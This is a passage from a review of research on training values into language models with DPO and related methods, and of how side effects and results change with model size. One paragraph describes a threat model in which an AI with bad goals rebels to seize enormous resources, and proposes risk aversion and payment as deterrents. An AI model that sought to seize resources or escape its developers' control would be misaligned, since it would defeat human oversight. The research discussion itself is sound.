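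The prompting tests used DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3 4B. Each prompt contained two, four or eight examples of decisions that strengthened security or suppressed power, stimulation or hedonism. Gains ranged from −0.18 to 0.83, while nVAT stayed between 0.09 and 0.15.

In one example, set at a crowded health fair, the model first offers to guide families to services and watch their children. When prompted to suppress the value of power, it chooses to wait quietly and let the families manage. The second response is less domineering but also less helpful, although Chen and Shen chose their examples because they showed large changes.

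They trained only Qwen3 4B, using LoRA. The figures below are averages over the checkpoints saved during each run.

| Target | DPO gain | DPO nVAT | SFT gain | SFT nVAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less power | 0.093 | 0.135 | −0.011 | 0.118 |
| Less stimulation | 0.081 | 0.111 | 0.253 | 0.110 |
| Less hedonism | 0.091 | 0.121 | 0.069 | 0.122 |
| More security | −0.148 | 0.121 | −0.118 | 0.101 |

Chen and Shen conclude that SFT achieves higher gains at a modest tax, while DPO's tax rises more steeply. Their averages support this only in part. SFT did clearly better on stimulation, but it did not reduce power, and both methods moved security the wrong way. In the power run, DPO's gain fell from 0.120 at step 120 to 0.109 at the last checkpoint, step 348, while its tax (nVAT) rose from 0.126 to 0.158.

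The tax is also very small. The reported figures must leave out each value's perfect correlation with itself, because the formula would otherwise give at least 1. An nVAT of 0.12 then corresponds to a typical correlation of only 0.04 between two values. Unrelated changes would produce an nVAT of 0.12 by chance with about 600 independent samples, or 0.03 with 9,000. Comparing two runs of the same unmodified model would show how much of the tax is noise.

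Varying beta from 0.01 to 0.5 hardly changed nVAT, but the average gain in those runs was only about 0.015, so these runs do not show how beta affects side effects when training works.

### Training several conflicting values

Developers usually want a model to be helpful, harmless and honest at once, and the pairs for one of these values often work against another. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *VC-Soup*, reduce the conflict by removing such pairs. Their method has four steps:

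1. Train a reward model for each value on that value's preference pairs.
2. Score both responses in every pair with all the reward models, and keep only the pairs on which the values agree well enough.
3. Run DPO separately on each filtered dataset, which gives one model per value.
4. Merge the models by averaging their weight changes in many different proportions. Test each mixture on a small validation set, and discard any that another mixture matches on every value and beats on at least one.

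Agreement in the second step has an exact definition. Let $g_i$ be the chosen response's lead over the rejected one according to reward model $i$, after putting the scores on a common scale. For $n$ values, the consistency of a pair is

$$\mathrm{VC}=\frac{g_1+\dots+g_n}{\sqrt{n}\,\sqrt{g_1^2+\dots+g_n^2}}$$

A pair with leads of 1 and 1 gets the maximum score of 1. Leads of 1 and −0.5 give 0.32, and leads of 1 and −1 give 0. With two values and a threshold of 0.7, nearly every remaining pair has a chosen response that is better on both values.

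The filter should also make merging safer, because it brought the two models' weight changes closer together. Under smoothness assumptions, the merged model's loss exceeds the weighted average of the two models' losses by at most $\tfrac12\lambda(1-\lambda)L\|\theta_1-\theta_2\|^2$, where $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the weight changes, $\lambda$ is the first model's share of the mixture, and $L$ limits how sharply the loss curves. The weight changes may be closer partly because training on fewer pairs made them smaller, but they also pointed in more similar directions, which smaller changes alone would not explain.

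All the experiments used Llama 2 7B with LoRA. In a test with three values, reward models gave these average scores, where higher is better:

| Training | Helpful | Harmless | Honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.27 | −0.52 | −3.24 |
| DPO for helpfulness only | 2.37 | −2.56 | −6.53 |
| DPO for harmlessness only | −1.62 | 1.12 | −14.39 |
| DPO for honesty only | 1.46 | −0.85 | 3.80 |
| One value after another | 0.33 | −0.14 | −13.87 |
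| All values together, losses added | 1.78 | 0.46 | 2.04 |
| VC-Soup | 2.62 | 0.11 | 4.44 |

Training for one value could seriously harm the others. The fairest comparison for VC-Soup is the run that adds the DPO losses together, because this amounts to mixing all the data with a weight for each dataset. VC-Soup scored 0.84 higher than that run on helpfulness and 2.40 higher on honesty, but 0.35 lower on harmlessness. Xu and colleagues report the best overall average for VC-Soup, but honesty dominates that average because its scores vary over a much wider range than the others.

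Most of the improvement seems to come from filtering. In the two-value experiment, plain DPO for helpfulness scored 2.37 on helpfulness and −2.56 on harmlessness. Filtering its data changed the scores to 2.10 and 0.12. Merging the two models trained on filtered data raised them to 2.20 and 0.57, while merging the two trained on unfiltered data gave 1.62 and −0.01.

The scores partly reflect whether the model had learned to answer questions. When asked how to get away with robbing a neighbour, the original Llama 2 continued with a news story about a robbery, and the model trained on the values in sequence repeated the same few sentences. GPT-4 also compared responses in the two-value experiments and judged VC-Soup's better than every other method's on each value.

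However, raising the filtering threshold narrowed the range of trade-offs the mixtures covered, so a developer had less freedom to favour one value. Filtering also discards the pairs in which a helpful answer is unsafe or a safe one is unhelpful, so the model gets little training in resolving these conflicts.

Two values can sometimes be trained together without problems. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025) used DPO to reduce toxicity and increase emotional awareness. Training for emotional awareness alone reduced toxicity about as much as training for both. Training only to reduce toxicity lowered it most, but all the DPO models gained similar amounts of emotional awareness.

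### DPO, the data or fine-tuning in general

Most of these side effects do not seem peculiar to DPO. Arora and colleagues repeated their training of Mistral Instruct with ORPO, which adds a preference term to SFT and needs no reference model. The frequency of each value had an average correlation of 0.95 with the DPO results, and the lowest correlations were 0.77 for engagement and 0.82 for honesty. This comparison did not cover refusals or human-like language.

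SFT can shift values at least as much as DPO. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured ten Schwartz values in Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 7B. SFT produced a larger shift than DPO in 19 of the 20 comparisons. The average shift was 0.63 for SFT and 0.43 for DPO in Llama, and 0.49 and 0.27 in Qwen. These figures measure the size of the shifts but not their direction, so they do not separate welcome changes from harmful ones. Chen and Shen's results also suggest that the effect is not specific to DPO, since prompting Qwen3 4B without any training gave an nVAT of 0.09 to 0.12, close to the figures for SFT and DPO.

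A method can also appear to have fewer side effects because it changes the model less. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values*, DPO training for both goals lowered toxicity by 0.159 and raised emotional awareness by 0.084. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, lowered toxicity by only 0.020 and raised emotional awareness by 0.029. A fair comparison would measure side effects after each method had changed the target by the same amount.

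The training data strongly affects what else changes. Xu and colleagues kept DPO, the starting model and beta the same, and filtering the pairs removed most of the loss of harmlessness that came with helpfulness. Accuracy may depend on the data too. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained on data that GPT-4 had rewritten to sound warmer, and found more sycophancy and more errors on factual questions. Arora and colleagues trained for empathy without a comparable loss of accuracy. They credit their source datasets, which were built partly to improve question answering, but the two studies also used different training methods, which could explain some of the difference.

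Likelihood displacement is the clearest exception, because it follows from the preference objective itself. Razin and colleagues could still prevent the loss of refusals by choosing which data to train on.

Few of these effects have been compared across model sizes. The models that Arora and colleagues trained differ in family as well as size, as do the two used by Zhang, Chen and colleagues. Bhatia and colleagues trained two sizes from each family and found no loss on four standard benchmarks, including MMLU, but these measure general ability, not unintended changes in values. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) measured such a change in models of 9B to 31B from two families, but the constitution training that produced it used distillation instead of DPO.

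## What happens when the same recipe is run at several model sizes

Two studies of risk aversion used DPO to train models of several sizes on the same value-labelled pairs, so they come close to isolating the effect of model size. The other evidence from multiple model sizes comes from training values with a different method or from applying DPO to school mathematics.

### Eighty examples and GPT-3

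The idea that size might help is older than DPO. In 2021, Solaiman and Dennison, in *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, fine-tuned versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with between 125 million and 175 billion parameters on just 80 questions and answers. They first wrote down positions on eight sensitive topics. On human appearance, for instance, they wanted the model to treat beauty as subjective and oppose unhealthy standards. Seventy of the questions covered broad subjects such as history and government policy, and ten covered topics on which GPT-3 had done badly. A professional writer supplied the answers, and because the method was SFT, the dataset had no rejected responses.

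Each model then answered 40 new questions three times. Human raters, who did not know which model had written an answer, scored how well it matched the stated position. The trained models' ratings rose with size. Automatic toxicity scores showed a similar trend, with the largest untrained model having the highest average toxicity and the largest trained model the lowest. The 175B model had the most room to improve, which explains some of its larger gain, but it also scored better than the smaller models after training.

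Solaiman and Dennison also trained control models on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia, and these models' toxicity was between that of the untrained and value-trained models. But GPT-3 was a base model that continued text, so the 80 careful answers also taught it to answer questions calmly and at some length, which the passages did not control for. Larger models may have picked up this habit more easily, and the raters may have rewarded it. The result is still good evidence that a large model can learn a set of values from very few examples, but the experiment did not use preference pairs, so it does not show how model size affects DPO.

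### A recipe for risk aversion

The closest tests of DPO train a model to be risk-averse about money and other resources. Unlike honesty or humour, this value has an exact definition. If $x$ is the change in the model's wealth in dollars, the target is to choose the option with the highest expected value of

$$u(x)=-e^{-0.01x}$$

Each extra dollar adds less to $u$ than the last. A coin flip for $100 or nothing has an expected utility of −0.684, the same as a sure $38, so the target agent would take a sure $40 instead. But it would prefer a 75% chance of $600 to a sure $5. The aim is a particular degree of caution, so a model that refused every gamble would be too cautious.

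Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs*, which motivates this research, suggests paying AI systems with bad goals for their work, so that they have something to lose by rebelling. A risk-neutral system might still prefer a small chance of seizing enormous resources to any payment developers could afford, but a sufficiently risk-averse one would prefer the payment. Developers can only afford to train on small sums, so the risk aversion would have to extend to stakes far larger than any in the training data.

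*Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2026) tests whether it does. It uses 600 preference pairs, each based on a choice between gambles with prizes of up to $100. The chosen response works through the utility calculation above and picks the option that scores highest. The rejected response does the calculation for a risk-neutral agent and picks the option with the highest expected payout.

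After DPO on these pairs, Qwen3 8B made the cautious choice in 52% of test gambles with astronomically large prizes, up from 2%. SFT on worked answers reached about 70%. The version of *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* listed by the ICML conference gives slightly different figures, 46% for DPO and 65% for SFT, but the effect is large in both. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues also fine-tuned a reward model, which scored risk-averse reasoning above the alternatives 99.6% of the time, so a model can evidently learn to recognise the target value far more reliably than it learns to act on it.

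The effects reportedly replicated in Qwen3 1.7B and 14B, and in a Gemma and a Llama model. The Qwen3 results are the most direct evidence that value training shifts larger models in the same direction as smaller ones, because the three Qwen3 models share a family and a generation. However, the largest is only about eight times the size of the smallest, and all three are small by current standards.

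### The same pairs at 9B to 31B

Dhoot and colleagues ran the recipe on larger and newer models. They used the same 600 pairs with a beta of 0.1, a rank-32 LoRA adapter and three passes through the data, or about 113 updates. They also ran SFT on 1,000 worked answers, and a variant called tie training, which replaces 300 of those answers with ones where two or three options are equally good.

The table shows how often each model made the choice that the utility function favours, averaged over medium, high and astronomical stakes.

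| Model | Before training | DPO | SFT | Tie training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 44% | 47% | 69% | 52% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 10% | 11% | 66% | 59% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 19% | 43% | 19% | 16% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 14% | 13% | 47% | 89% |

DPO had a clear effect only on the 27B Qwen. The 9B Qwen's three-point rise is within sampling error. This difference may not be due to size, because the two Qwen models also come from different releases, 3.5 and 3.8. The Gemma models share a release, so they make a cleaner comparison. DPO failed at both Gemma sizes, and the 31B model's score did not change at all.

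DPO probably taught the 27B Qwen some real risk aversion, although its scores on two tests could also mean that it had become less consistent. On a separate test for excessive caution, which uses gambles where an overly timid agent makes the wrong choice, its score fell from 68% to 58% after DPO. It scored 43% on the earlier test, and random guessing between two options would score 50% on both. But when the model had to commit to an option through a tool call, its share of correct cautious choices rose from 57% to 79%, and it still accepted 92% of the gambles that it should accept. Random guessing would not have produced both results.

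The failure at 9B is stranger. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues had raised cautious choices at astronomical stakes by about 50 points in a Qwen model of almost the same size, whereas Dhoot and colleagues found 40.5% both before and after training. Size cannot explain the difference. The newer model started much higher, which left less room for improvement, though still plenty. Another possible cause is that the Qwen training examples put their calculations in the model's private reasoning channel, while the evaluation switched that reasoning off. This might have weakened the results for Qwen, but not for Gemma, whose training examples had no such channel.

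The runs were also very short. Bhatia and colleagues shifted stances a long way, but their runs probably lasted about eight times as many updates. Dhoot and colleagues used the recipe's settings unchanged for every model and did not report how far each DPO-trained model had moved from its reference model. The null results therefore show that this exact recipe does not transfer reliably, but they are much weaker evidence on whether DPO could train risk aversion into a 31B model with more steps or a different learning rate.

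The best method also changed with size. In Qwen, SFT worked best at 9B and had no effect at 27B, where DPO worked best. In Gemma, SFT beat tie training at 12B and lost to it by 41 points at 31B. In both families, a team that chose its method from the smaller model's results would have chosen badly for the larger model. Each figure comes from a single training run, so some of these reversals might disappear if the runs were repeated.

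### Distilling a constitution

The main experiment of Dhoot and colleagues used a different method. They wrote 12 versions of a constitution for a risk-averse character and trained each model to behave as though the constitution were always in its prompt. The model being trained, the student, writes responses to open-ended questions about uncertain decisions, such as whether to leave a stable job for a better-paid but less secure one. A frozen copy of the same model, the teacher, has the constitution in its system prompt and calculates how likely it would have been to write each token. For a token $y_t$ in a response to prompt $x$, with constitution $c$, the training signal is

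$$A_t=\log\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t\,|\,c,x,y_{<t})-\log\pi_{\text{student}}(y_t\,|\,x,y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before it. The student becomes more likely to write tokens with a positive signal and less likely to write those with a negative one. DPO also compares a model with a frozen copy, but there the copy marks the starting point. Here it is the destination.

All four models made the target choice in 83–89% of cases with a constitution in the prompt, but they differed greatly in how much of this behaviour they kept once the constitution was removed. The next table shows results over the course of training for one of the better constitutions. Token counts cover the responses that the student wrote, and the full runs used 27 to 31 million tokens.

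| Model | Before training | 2 million tokens | 8 million tokens | Full run | Constitution in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 44.3% | 58.5% | 56.7% | 53.7% | 84.6% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 9.7% | 32.7% | 67.1% | 84.8% | 87.0% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 18.7% | 30.5% | 34.1% | 36.7% | 84.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 13.8% | 21.0% | 73.7% | 90.5% | 87.8% |

Dhoot and colleagues conclude that model choice and the amount of training mattered most, and the table supports this. The 31B model had the highest score at the end of training, although scores at 2 million tokens fell steadily with size from the 9B model to the 31B. Someone who stopped training at 2 million tokens would probably have concluded that larger models resist this kind of training. The Gemma models made most of their gains after 2 million tokens, by which point the 9B Qwen had already peaked.

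A fixed training budget can therefore produce a difference between model sizes that would disappear with longer training. This is also a reason for caution about the DPO results, because 600 pairs seen three times amount to only 3,600 responses, compared with 64,000 in a full distillation run.

The wording of the constitution mattered more in the larger Gemma model. Half of the constitutions described the character in statements such as "I am risk-averse", and the other half gave procedures to follow whenever a decision involved resources. Averaged over the six constitutions of each kind, the 12B model reached 80% with statements and 74% with procedures, while the 31B model reached 80% and 57%. Testing only the 12B model would have identified the better wording but greatly underestimated how much the choice mattered at 31B. Statements also did better than procedures in both Qwen models, by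 about four points.

### How much of the family difference is the test

The gap between Gemma and Qwen could partly come from LoRA. Some of Qwen's attention layers lack the weight matrices that the adapter was designed to modify, so Dhoot and colleagues did not adapt those layers. The adapters amounted to about 0.6% of the parameters in the Qwen models, compared with 0.8% and 1.1% in the Gemma models. Yet the 27B Qwen ended up closer to its teacher on the training prompts than any other model. It may have started closer too, but its final closeness suggests that it learned to imitate the teacher fairly easily and was less able to apply what it learned to the test gambles.

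Tests in other formats support the same conclusion. Dhoot and colleagues took the best distilled version of each model and tested it on similar decisions in four new formats. These hid the choice inside a longer task, required a tool call, replaced numerical probabilities with words such as "likely", or asked the model to divide a budget. The average rate of target choices was as follows.

| Model | Before training | After DPO | After distillation |
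|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 55% | 52% | 90% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 47% | 46% | 77% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 28% | 49% | 95% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 53% | 51% | 75% |

The order of the families has reversed. The 27B Qwen, which reached only 39% on the standard benchmark with this constitution, now does best, and the 31B Gemma does worst. This is probably because the standard benchmark has a system prompt telling the model to think briefly and return only the label of its choice, while the new tests have no such prompt. The constitution calls for writing out the calculation, and the trained Qwen models wrote it out at length when dividing a budget. The 31B Gemma put nothing into the gamble every time, typically answering in two tokens. It also rejected every favourable gamble in a further set designed to check its calibration.

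The larger Gemma learned to be cautious, but in some formats it was also cautious when it didn't need to be. A researcher who used only the standard benchmark would have called it the most successful model in the study.

Changing the format makes less difference for DPO. The 27B Qwen is again the only model that clearly improved, but the averages hide some large shifts. DPO changed the 9B Qwen's behaviour considerably, though not consistently in the intended direction. Its score rose from 9% to 73% on dividing a budget and fell from 70% to 20% when words replaced the probabilities.

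### Side effects at each size

Distillation made all four models more likely to prefer a smaller reward now to a larger one later. Dhoot and colleagues call this a preference for myopic reward, and it was the largest side effect that appeared in all four models. As a control, they also distilled a constitution that didn't mention risk, for a character who looks after a small-town mineral museum.

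| Model | Before training | After DPO | After risk-averse distillation, average | After mineral-museum distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 55% | 50% | 68% | 63% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 25% | 30% | 43% | 28% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 33% | 36% | 72% | 53% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 7% | 7% | 26% | 6% |

In the Qwen models, the museum character alone produced about half of the increase, which suggests that much of the effect there comes from distillation itself. In the Gemma models, most or all of the increase depended on the risk-averse content. An agent that dislikes uncertainty may well reason that a delayed reward is less certain.

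The side effect was 39 points in the 27B Qwen and 13 in the 9B, but almost the same in the two Gemma models. The intended effect on the standard benchmark was also larger in the bigger Qwen, though still far smaller than in either Gemma. Across these four models, side effects did not consistently grow or shrink with size.

DPO had much less effect on myopic reward, which is unsurprising in the three models where it barely changed target choices. The 27B Qwen is more informative, because DPO raised its target choices by 25 points but myopic reward by only 3. The model's agreement with risk-averse statements about itself also hardly changed, going from 53% to 55%. After distillation with statement-style constitutions, the same model agreed with about 95% of those statements but made the target choice in only about a third of the standard gambles.

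A test of self-description would therefore have shown a near-perfect result for distillation and almost nothing for DPO, while the test of choices favoured DPO. The larger Qwen is a clear example of why Maiya and colleagues avoided self-descriptions. Comparing expressed values across model sizes requires measuring the same kind of response at each size, and preferably more than one kind.

Distillation hardly changed general ability. Every model's average score on a corrected version of MMLU stayed within 1.5 percentage points of its score before distillation.

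### When the best method changes with size

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, compared training methods across sizes more systematically, using Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B and 7B parameters. The task was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, so the results are about DPO but not about training on values. DPO's preference pairs came from the models' own attempts at the training problems, while SFT used the dataset's solutions.

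Li reports that SimPO went from last at 3B to first at 7B, while SFT went from first to last. DPO ranked between them at both sizes. These results depend heavily on how the answers are scored, though. Strict scoring requires the answer in the expected format, while flexible scoring accepts a correct number elsewhere in the response.

| Size and scoring | Before training | SFT | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
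| 1.5B, strict | 31.2% | 54.4% | 49.1% | 38.7% |
| 3B, strict | 10.7% | 18.4% | 14.4% | 6.9% |
| 3B, flexible | 62.9% | 44.3% | 42.9% | 40.6% |
| 7B, strict | 75.8% | 76.4% | 83.9% | 85.8% |
| 7B, flexible | Not reported | 80.3% | 85.0% | 81.0% |

Before training, the 3B model could solve most problems but rarely wrote the answer in the required format. Under flexible scoring, all three methods lowered its score by about 20 points. The strict scores at this size are therefore weak evidence of which method best improves mathematical ability.

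At 7B, DPO ranks first under flexible scoring and SimPO drops to fourth of the five methods tested, just above SFT. SimPO's rise to the top is therefore largely due to formatting. SFT's fall is more robust, since it was the best method at 1.5B and the worst at 7B under either kind of scoring.

That fall may have happened because the 7B model already solved three-quarters of the problems, so it had little to gain from imitating the dataset's solutions. This explanation may not apply to values, since a large model that rarely gives traditional advice, for example, could still learn a lot from examples of it. However, the Qwen results on risk aversion show the same pattern, with SFT ahead of DPO in the smaller model and behind it in the larger. Two single runs in models from different releases are weak support, but they make the pattern worth testing on other values.

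The 7B models were also the only ones trained exclusively with LoRA. Li trained the 3B model with and without LoRA, and the results differed by less than two points. LoRA is therefore unlikely to have caused the reversal, although it might behave differently at 7B. The 7B runs also took about 27 times as long as the 3B runs. The difference in model size, a little over twofold, is unlikely to explain this, so something else about the set-up may have changed.

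Li also compared plain DPO with 19 other preference methods at 1.5B, running each five times. None was significantly better, and only SimPO was significantly worse. The methods may still differ in quality, because five runs each and a strict correction for 19 comparisons make differences hard to detect. The best alternative, ORPO, scored four points higher than plain DPO on average, and even that gap was not significant. All the methods used their published default settings, so tuning could change the order.

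The differences between methods nearly disappeared outside the training task. Five methods whose GSM8K scores at 1.5B parameters spanned 19 points scored within 0.6 points of each other on MATH, a harder set of problems. A method's lead may therefore reflect how well it fits one task and answer format. This is a reason to compare methods for training values on requests that look different from the training prompts, as the tests of risk aversion in new formats did.

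### Could larger models be harder to change?

Im and Li's theorem leaves out the number of parameters, but two other lines of research suggest that size might work against value training.

In *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024), Ji and colleagues found that a model trained towards a behaviour tends to return to its earlier behaviour under further training. They trained models to write positive reviews or safe answers, then trained them on a small amount of data showing the opposite. The original positive or safe behaviour declined quickly at first, then more slowly. The initial drop was steeper in larger models and in those with more pretraining. The researchers suggest that what a model learns in pretraining is much harder to dislodge because pretraining uses far more data than later training.

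These experiments mainly used SFT, on models of up to about 7B parameters. They tested behaviours close to values, but they do not establish that a larger model would lose a DPO-trained value more easily, nor do they imply that the value would be harder to train into it. The 31B Gemma became risk-averse more slowly than the 12B, but with the better constitutions it ended up at least as risk-averse.

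A less worrying interpretation is that Ji and colleagues' result reflects quick learning more than a pull back towards pretraining. Solaiman and Dennison found that larger models changed more after training on 80 examples. If larger models generally learn more from each example, they should also change faster when the examples point the other way. To separate the two explanations, researchers could train models of several sizes on a value they did not originally favour, then on its opposite, and compare the number of pairs needed in each direction. Bhatia and colleagues' pairs on disputed topics would suit this test because the labels can be swapped.

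The practical risk is that further training undoes the value training. If value training is the last stage, there is no further training, so the risk matters much more when a developer trains a value into a model and customers then fine-tune it for their own purposes.

The other concern is that a larger model may learn the wrong thing from the pairs. The Deep Value Benchmark, published in 2025 by Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, shows a model a user's choices, in which a value and a style always go together. The user might consistently choose formally worded options that avoid harm over informally worded options that promote justice. The model then has to predict whether the user will choose a formal option that promotes justice or an informal one that avoids harm. If it has inferred the value, it should predict the informal option.

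Nine models followed the value at an average rate of 0.30, below the 0.50 expected from guessing. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. The models saw the choices as examples in a prompt and their weights didn't change, so this is evidence about values and model size but not about DPO. The worry is still relevant to DPO, which can also pick up a consistent difference in style, such as the one between teacher and student in Maiya and colleagues' pairs.

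One comparison in the risk-aversion experiments points in the opposite direction. Under the constitutions, the model should be cautious with its own resources but follow a user's preferences when handling the user's money. After distillation, both Gemma models were much more cautious with their own computing budget. With a user's money, the 12B model's rate of cautious choices rose from 23% to 46%, while the 31B model's rose only from 21% to 25%. The larger model seems to have kept its caution to its own resources. However, it had a written rule to learn from, which preference pairs usually lack. When Dhoot and colleagues used DPO on the 27B Qwen, the rate of cautious choices with users' money rose from 32% to 46%.

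Removing the correlation between value and style in the preference pairs would reduce the risk at any model size. For example, if half of the honest responses and half of the dishonest ones are formal, formality no longer predicts which response is preferred.

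## What is known from models of 70 billion parameters and more

Developers have used DPO on models of up to 405 billion parameters, but mostly to train general assistants, as with Nemotron. The most direct evidence on values comes from an experiment that trained an 8B and a 70B model on the same preference pairs.

### DPO as a stage in training large assistants

Meta's Llama 3 family includes models of up to 405 billion parameters. According to *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models, Meta tried both PPO and DPO and found that DPO needed less computation for large models and performed better. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and a beta of 0.1 for DPO, along with two changes to the loss that made training more stable.

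Meta's researchers left formatting markers, such as the one that ends a response, out of the DPO loss. Both responses in a pair contain these markers, and the researchers suspected that DPO was pushing their probability both up and down. The gradients from identical opening words cancel, but those from an end marker generally do not, because it follows different text in each response. The researchers also added an SFT term on the chosen response, with a weight of 0.2, to prevent likelihood displacement, in which that response's probability falls.

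*Tulu 3* (2024), from the Allen Institute for AI, compares plain DPO with SimPO and with a length-normalised version of DPO. Only the length-normalised version improved on the starting model overall. It divides each response's log-probability change by its number of tokens, $|y|$, so the margin becomes

$$m=\beta\left(\frac{\Delta_w}{|y_w|}-\frac{\Delta_l}{|y_l|}\right)$$

This makes its beta look very large, but for two responses of 250 tokens each, a beta of 25 in this version has the same effect as 0.1 in plain DPO. The institute tested learning rates separately on its 70B model and later extended the recipe to a 405B model.

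*Olmo 3* (2025) describes the institute's next model family, which goes up to 32B parameters. Further SFT on reasoning written by Qwen3 32B made the Olmo model worse. The same reasoning became useful again when the researchers paired it with even weaker responses and ran DPO. They call this delta learning, because the difference in quality within a pair matters more than how good either response is. A wide value gap helps for much the same reason, but the two gaps are not interchangeable, because responses from a strong and a weak model differ in accuracy, fluency and much else but may express the same values.

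The effect of DPO can also depend on a large model's design. Many of the biggest open models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only some of their weights. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) reports that DPO at first made such a model less accurate than it had been after SFT, although the same recipe caused no such loss in an ordinary model. The developers had set up mechanisms to spread tokens evenly across the experts at the much higher learning rates of earlier stages. After they switched these off, DPO made responses more helpful without harming reasoning. Tests on a small ordinary model alone would not have revealed this problem.

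### What had to change at 70B

*Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes DPO in models of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters in unusual detail. ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre lead the development of Apertus, a family of open models. Both sizes were trained with SFT, then with reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, and then with DPO.

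To make a fixed set of pairs, the researchers had 24 models respond to every prompt. Qwen3 235B scored each response from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction following. For each prompt, the response with the highest average score became the chosen one and the lowest became the rejected one, which gave 245,898 pairs. Across 6.2 million responses, the correlations between the four scores ranged from 0.84 to 0.92, so the judge was mostly measuring general quality rather than honesty in particular.

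The researchers also used online DPO, in which the model writes several new responses to each prompt during training and a judge picks the best and worst. Online DPO alone worked well at 8B but led to short, brittle responses at 70B, so they trained the larger model on the fixed pairs before using online DPO.

The model's size could have caused this failure, but so could its short responses. Reinforcement learning had already cut the 70B model's average response from 367 tokens to 253, and DPO on the fixed pairs raised it to 495. Online DPO trains on the model's own responses, so if those are all short, it has no longer ones to choose. The fixed pairs came from other models and could teach it to write more.

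For the 70B model, the researchers kept beta at 0.1 in the online stage but halved the learning rate, from 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 2.5 × 10⁻⁶, and doubled the number of prompts in each update. Their earlier tests on an 8B model showed that beta and the learning rate have to be chosen together. With length-normalised DPO, a larger beta allowed a higher learning rate, and some combinations left the model no better than after SFT.

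After these adjustments, DPO raised the average score on 37 benchmarks by 5.5 points at 8B and 5.9 at 70B. The two models differed much more on some individual benchmarks. On AlpacaEval, in which a model judges responses to everyday requests, the gain was 12 points at 8B and 34 at 70B. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, the 8B model gained 2 points and the 70B model lost 8.5. Because the larger model had an extra stage of DPO, these differences cannot be attributed to size alone.

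### The same value pairs at 8B and 70B

Zhang and colleagues came closest to testing whether value training carries over to a 70B model. They took opening messages from PRISM, with four candidate responses to each, and used GPT-4o to pick the response that best expressed a target value. They paired that response with each of the other three. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, first with supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses and then with DPO on the pairs.

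The judge then compared the trained model's responses to 608 new prompts with those of the same model before training. The table gives the share of comparisons that the trained model won, so 50% means no change. Llama 3.3 70B had written the four candidates independently in the "ordinary" sets and all at once, by negatively correlated sampling, in the "varied" sets.

| Value trained | Ordinary, 8B | Ordinary, 70B | Varied, 8B | Varied, 70B |
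|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 53% | 51% | 70% | 64% |
| Traditional | 49% | 50% | 81% | 82% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 59% | 96% | 87% |
| Survival | 51% | 58% | 81% | 85% |

With varied candidates, DPO moved all four values in the intended direction in both the 8B and 70B models. The average win rate was 82% at 8B and 79% at 70B, so by this measure the effect carried over to the larger model.

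The varied dataset also beat the ordinary one for every value at both sizes, usually by a wide margin. A team that compared the two on the 8B model would therefore have picked the right one for the 70B model.

The same would be true of a team choosing a training method, at least on average. GRPO is the reinforcement learning method, and prompting means putting ten example prompts and their chosen responses in the system prompt. The average win rates with the varied data were as follows.

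| Method | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 57% | 63% |
| SFT | 69% | 69% |
| SFT, then GRPO | 79% | 72% |
| SFT, then DPO | 82% | 79% |

The methods ranked in the same order at 8B and 70B, whereas the best method changed with model size in the risk-aversion experiments of Dhoot and colleagues. But the gap between DPO and prompting shrank from 25 points at 8B to 16 at 70B, mainly because the larger model made better use of the examples. Contrary to the average ranking, GRPO beat DPO slightly on traditional values at 8B and on survival values at 70B.

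When Zhang and colleagues first trained the 70B model towards self-expression, using the usual beta of 0.05, it began counting (1, 2, 3 and so on) or repeating itself at the end of its responses. They raised beta to 0.2 for that value, which fixed the problem. The higher beta may also explain why self-expression had the largest drop between the two model sizes. Without self-expression, the average win rate is 77% for both models.

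The learning rate may have contributed to the collapse as much as model size did. Zhang and colleagues used 2 × 10⁻⁵ at both sizes, which is twice Meta's rate and eight times the rate used in the online stage for the 70B Apertus. They also mention neither of Meta's stabilising changes in describing the runs. Whatever the cause, copying every setting from the 8B run would have produced an unusable model for one value in four.

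The result has important limits. A win rate measures how often the trained model's response was the more traditional one, but not how much more traditional it was. Each model is also compared with its own earlier version, so equal win rates do not mean that the two trained models are equally traditional. The models come from different Llama releases, and the 70B model had generated the candidate responses, which might have made the pairs easier for it to learn from.

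The same judge labelled the training pairs and scored the results. This suited the researchers' aim of comparing ways to produce candidates, but a model could win by learning the judge's mistakes. The same judge scored both model sizes, so this weakness affects the absolute win rates more than the comparison between sizes. The experiment is still much better evidence about values at 70B than any general assistant's benchmark scores.

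### Training towards a Swiss charter

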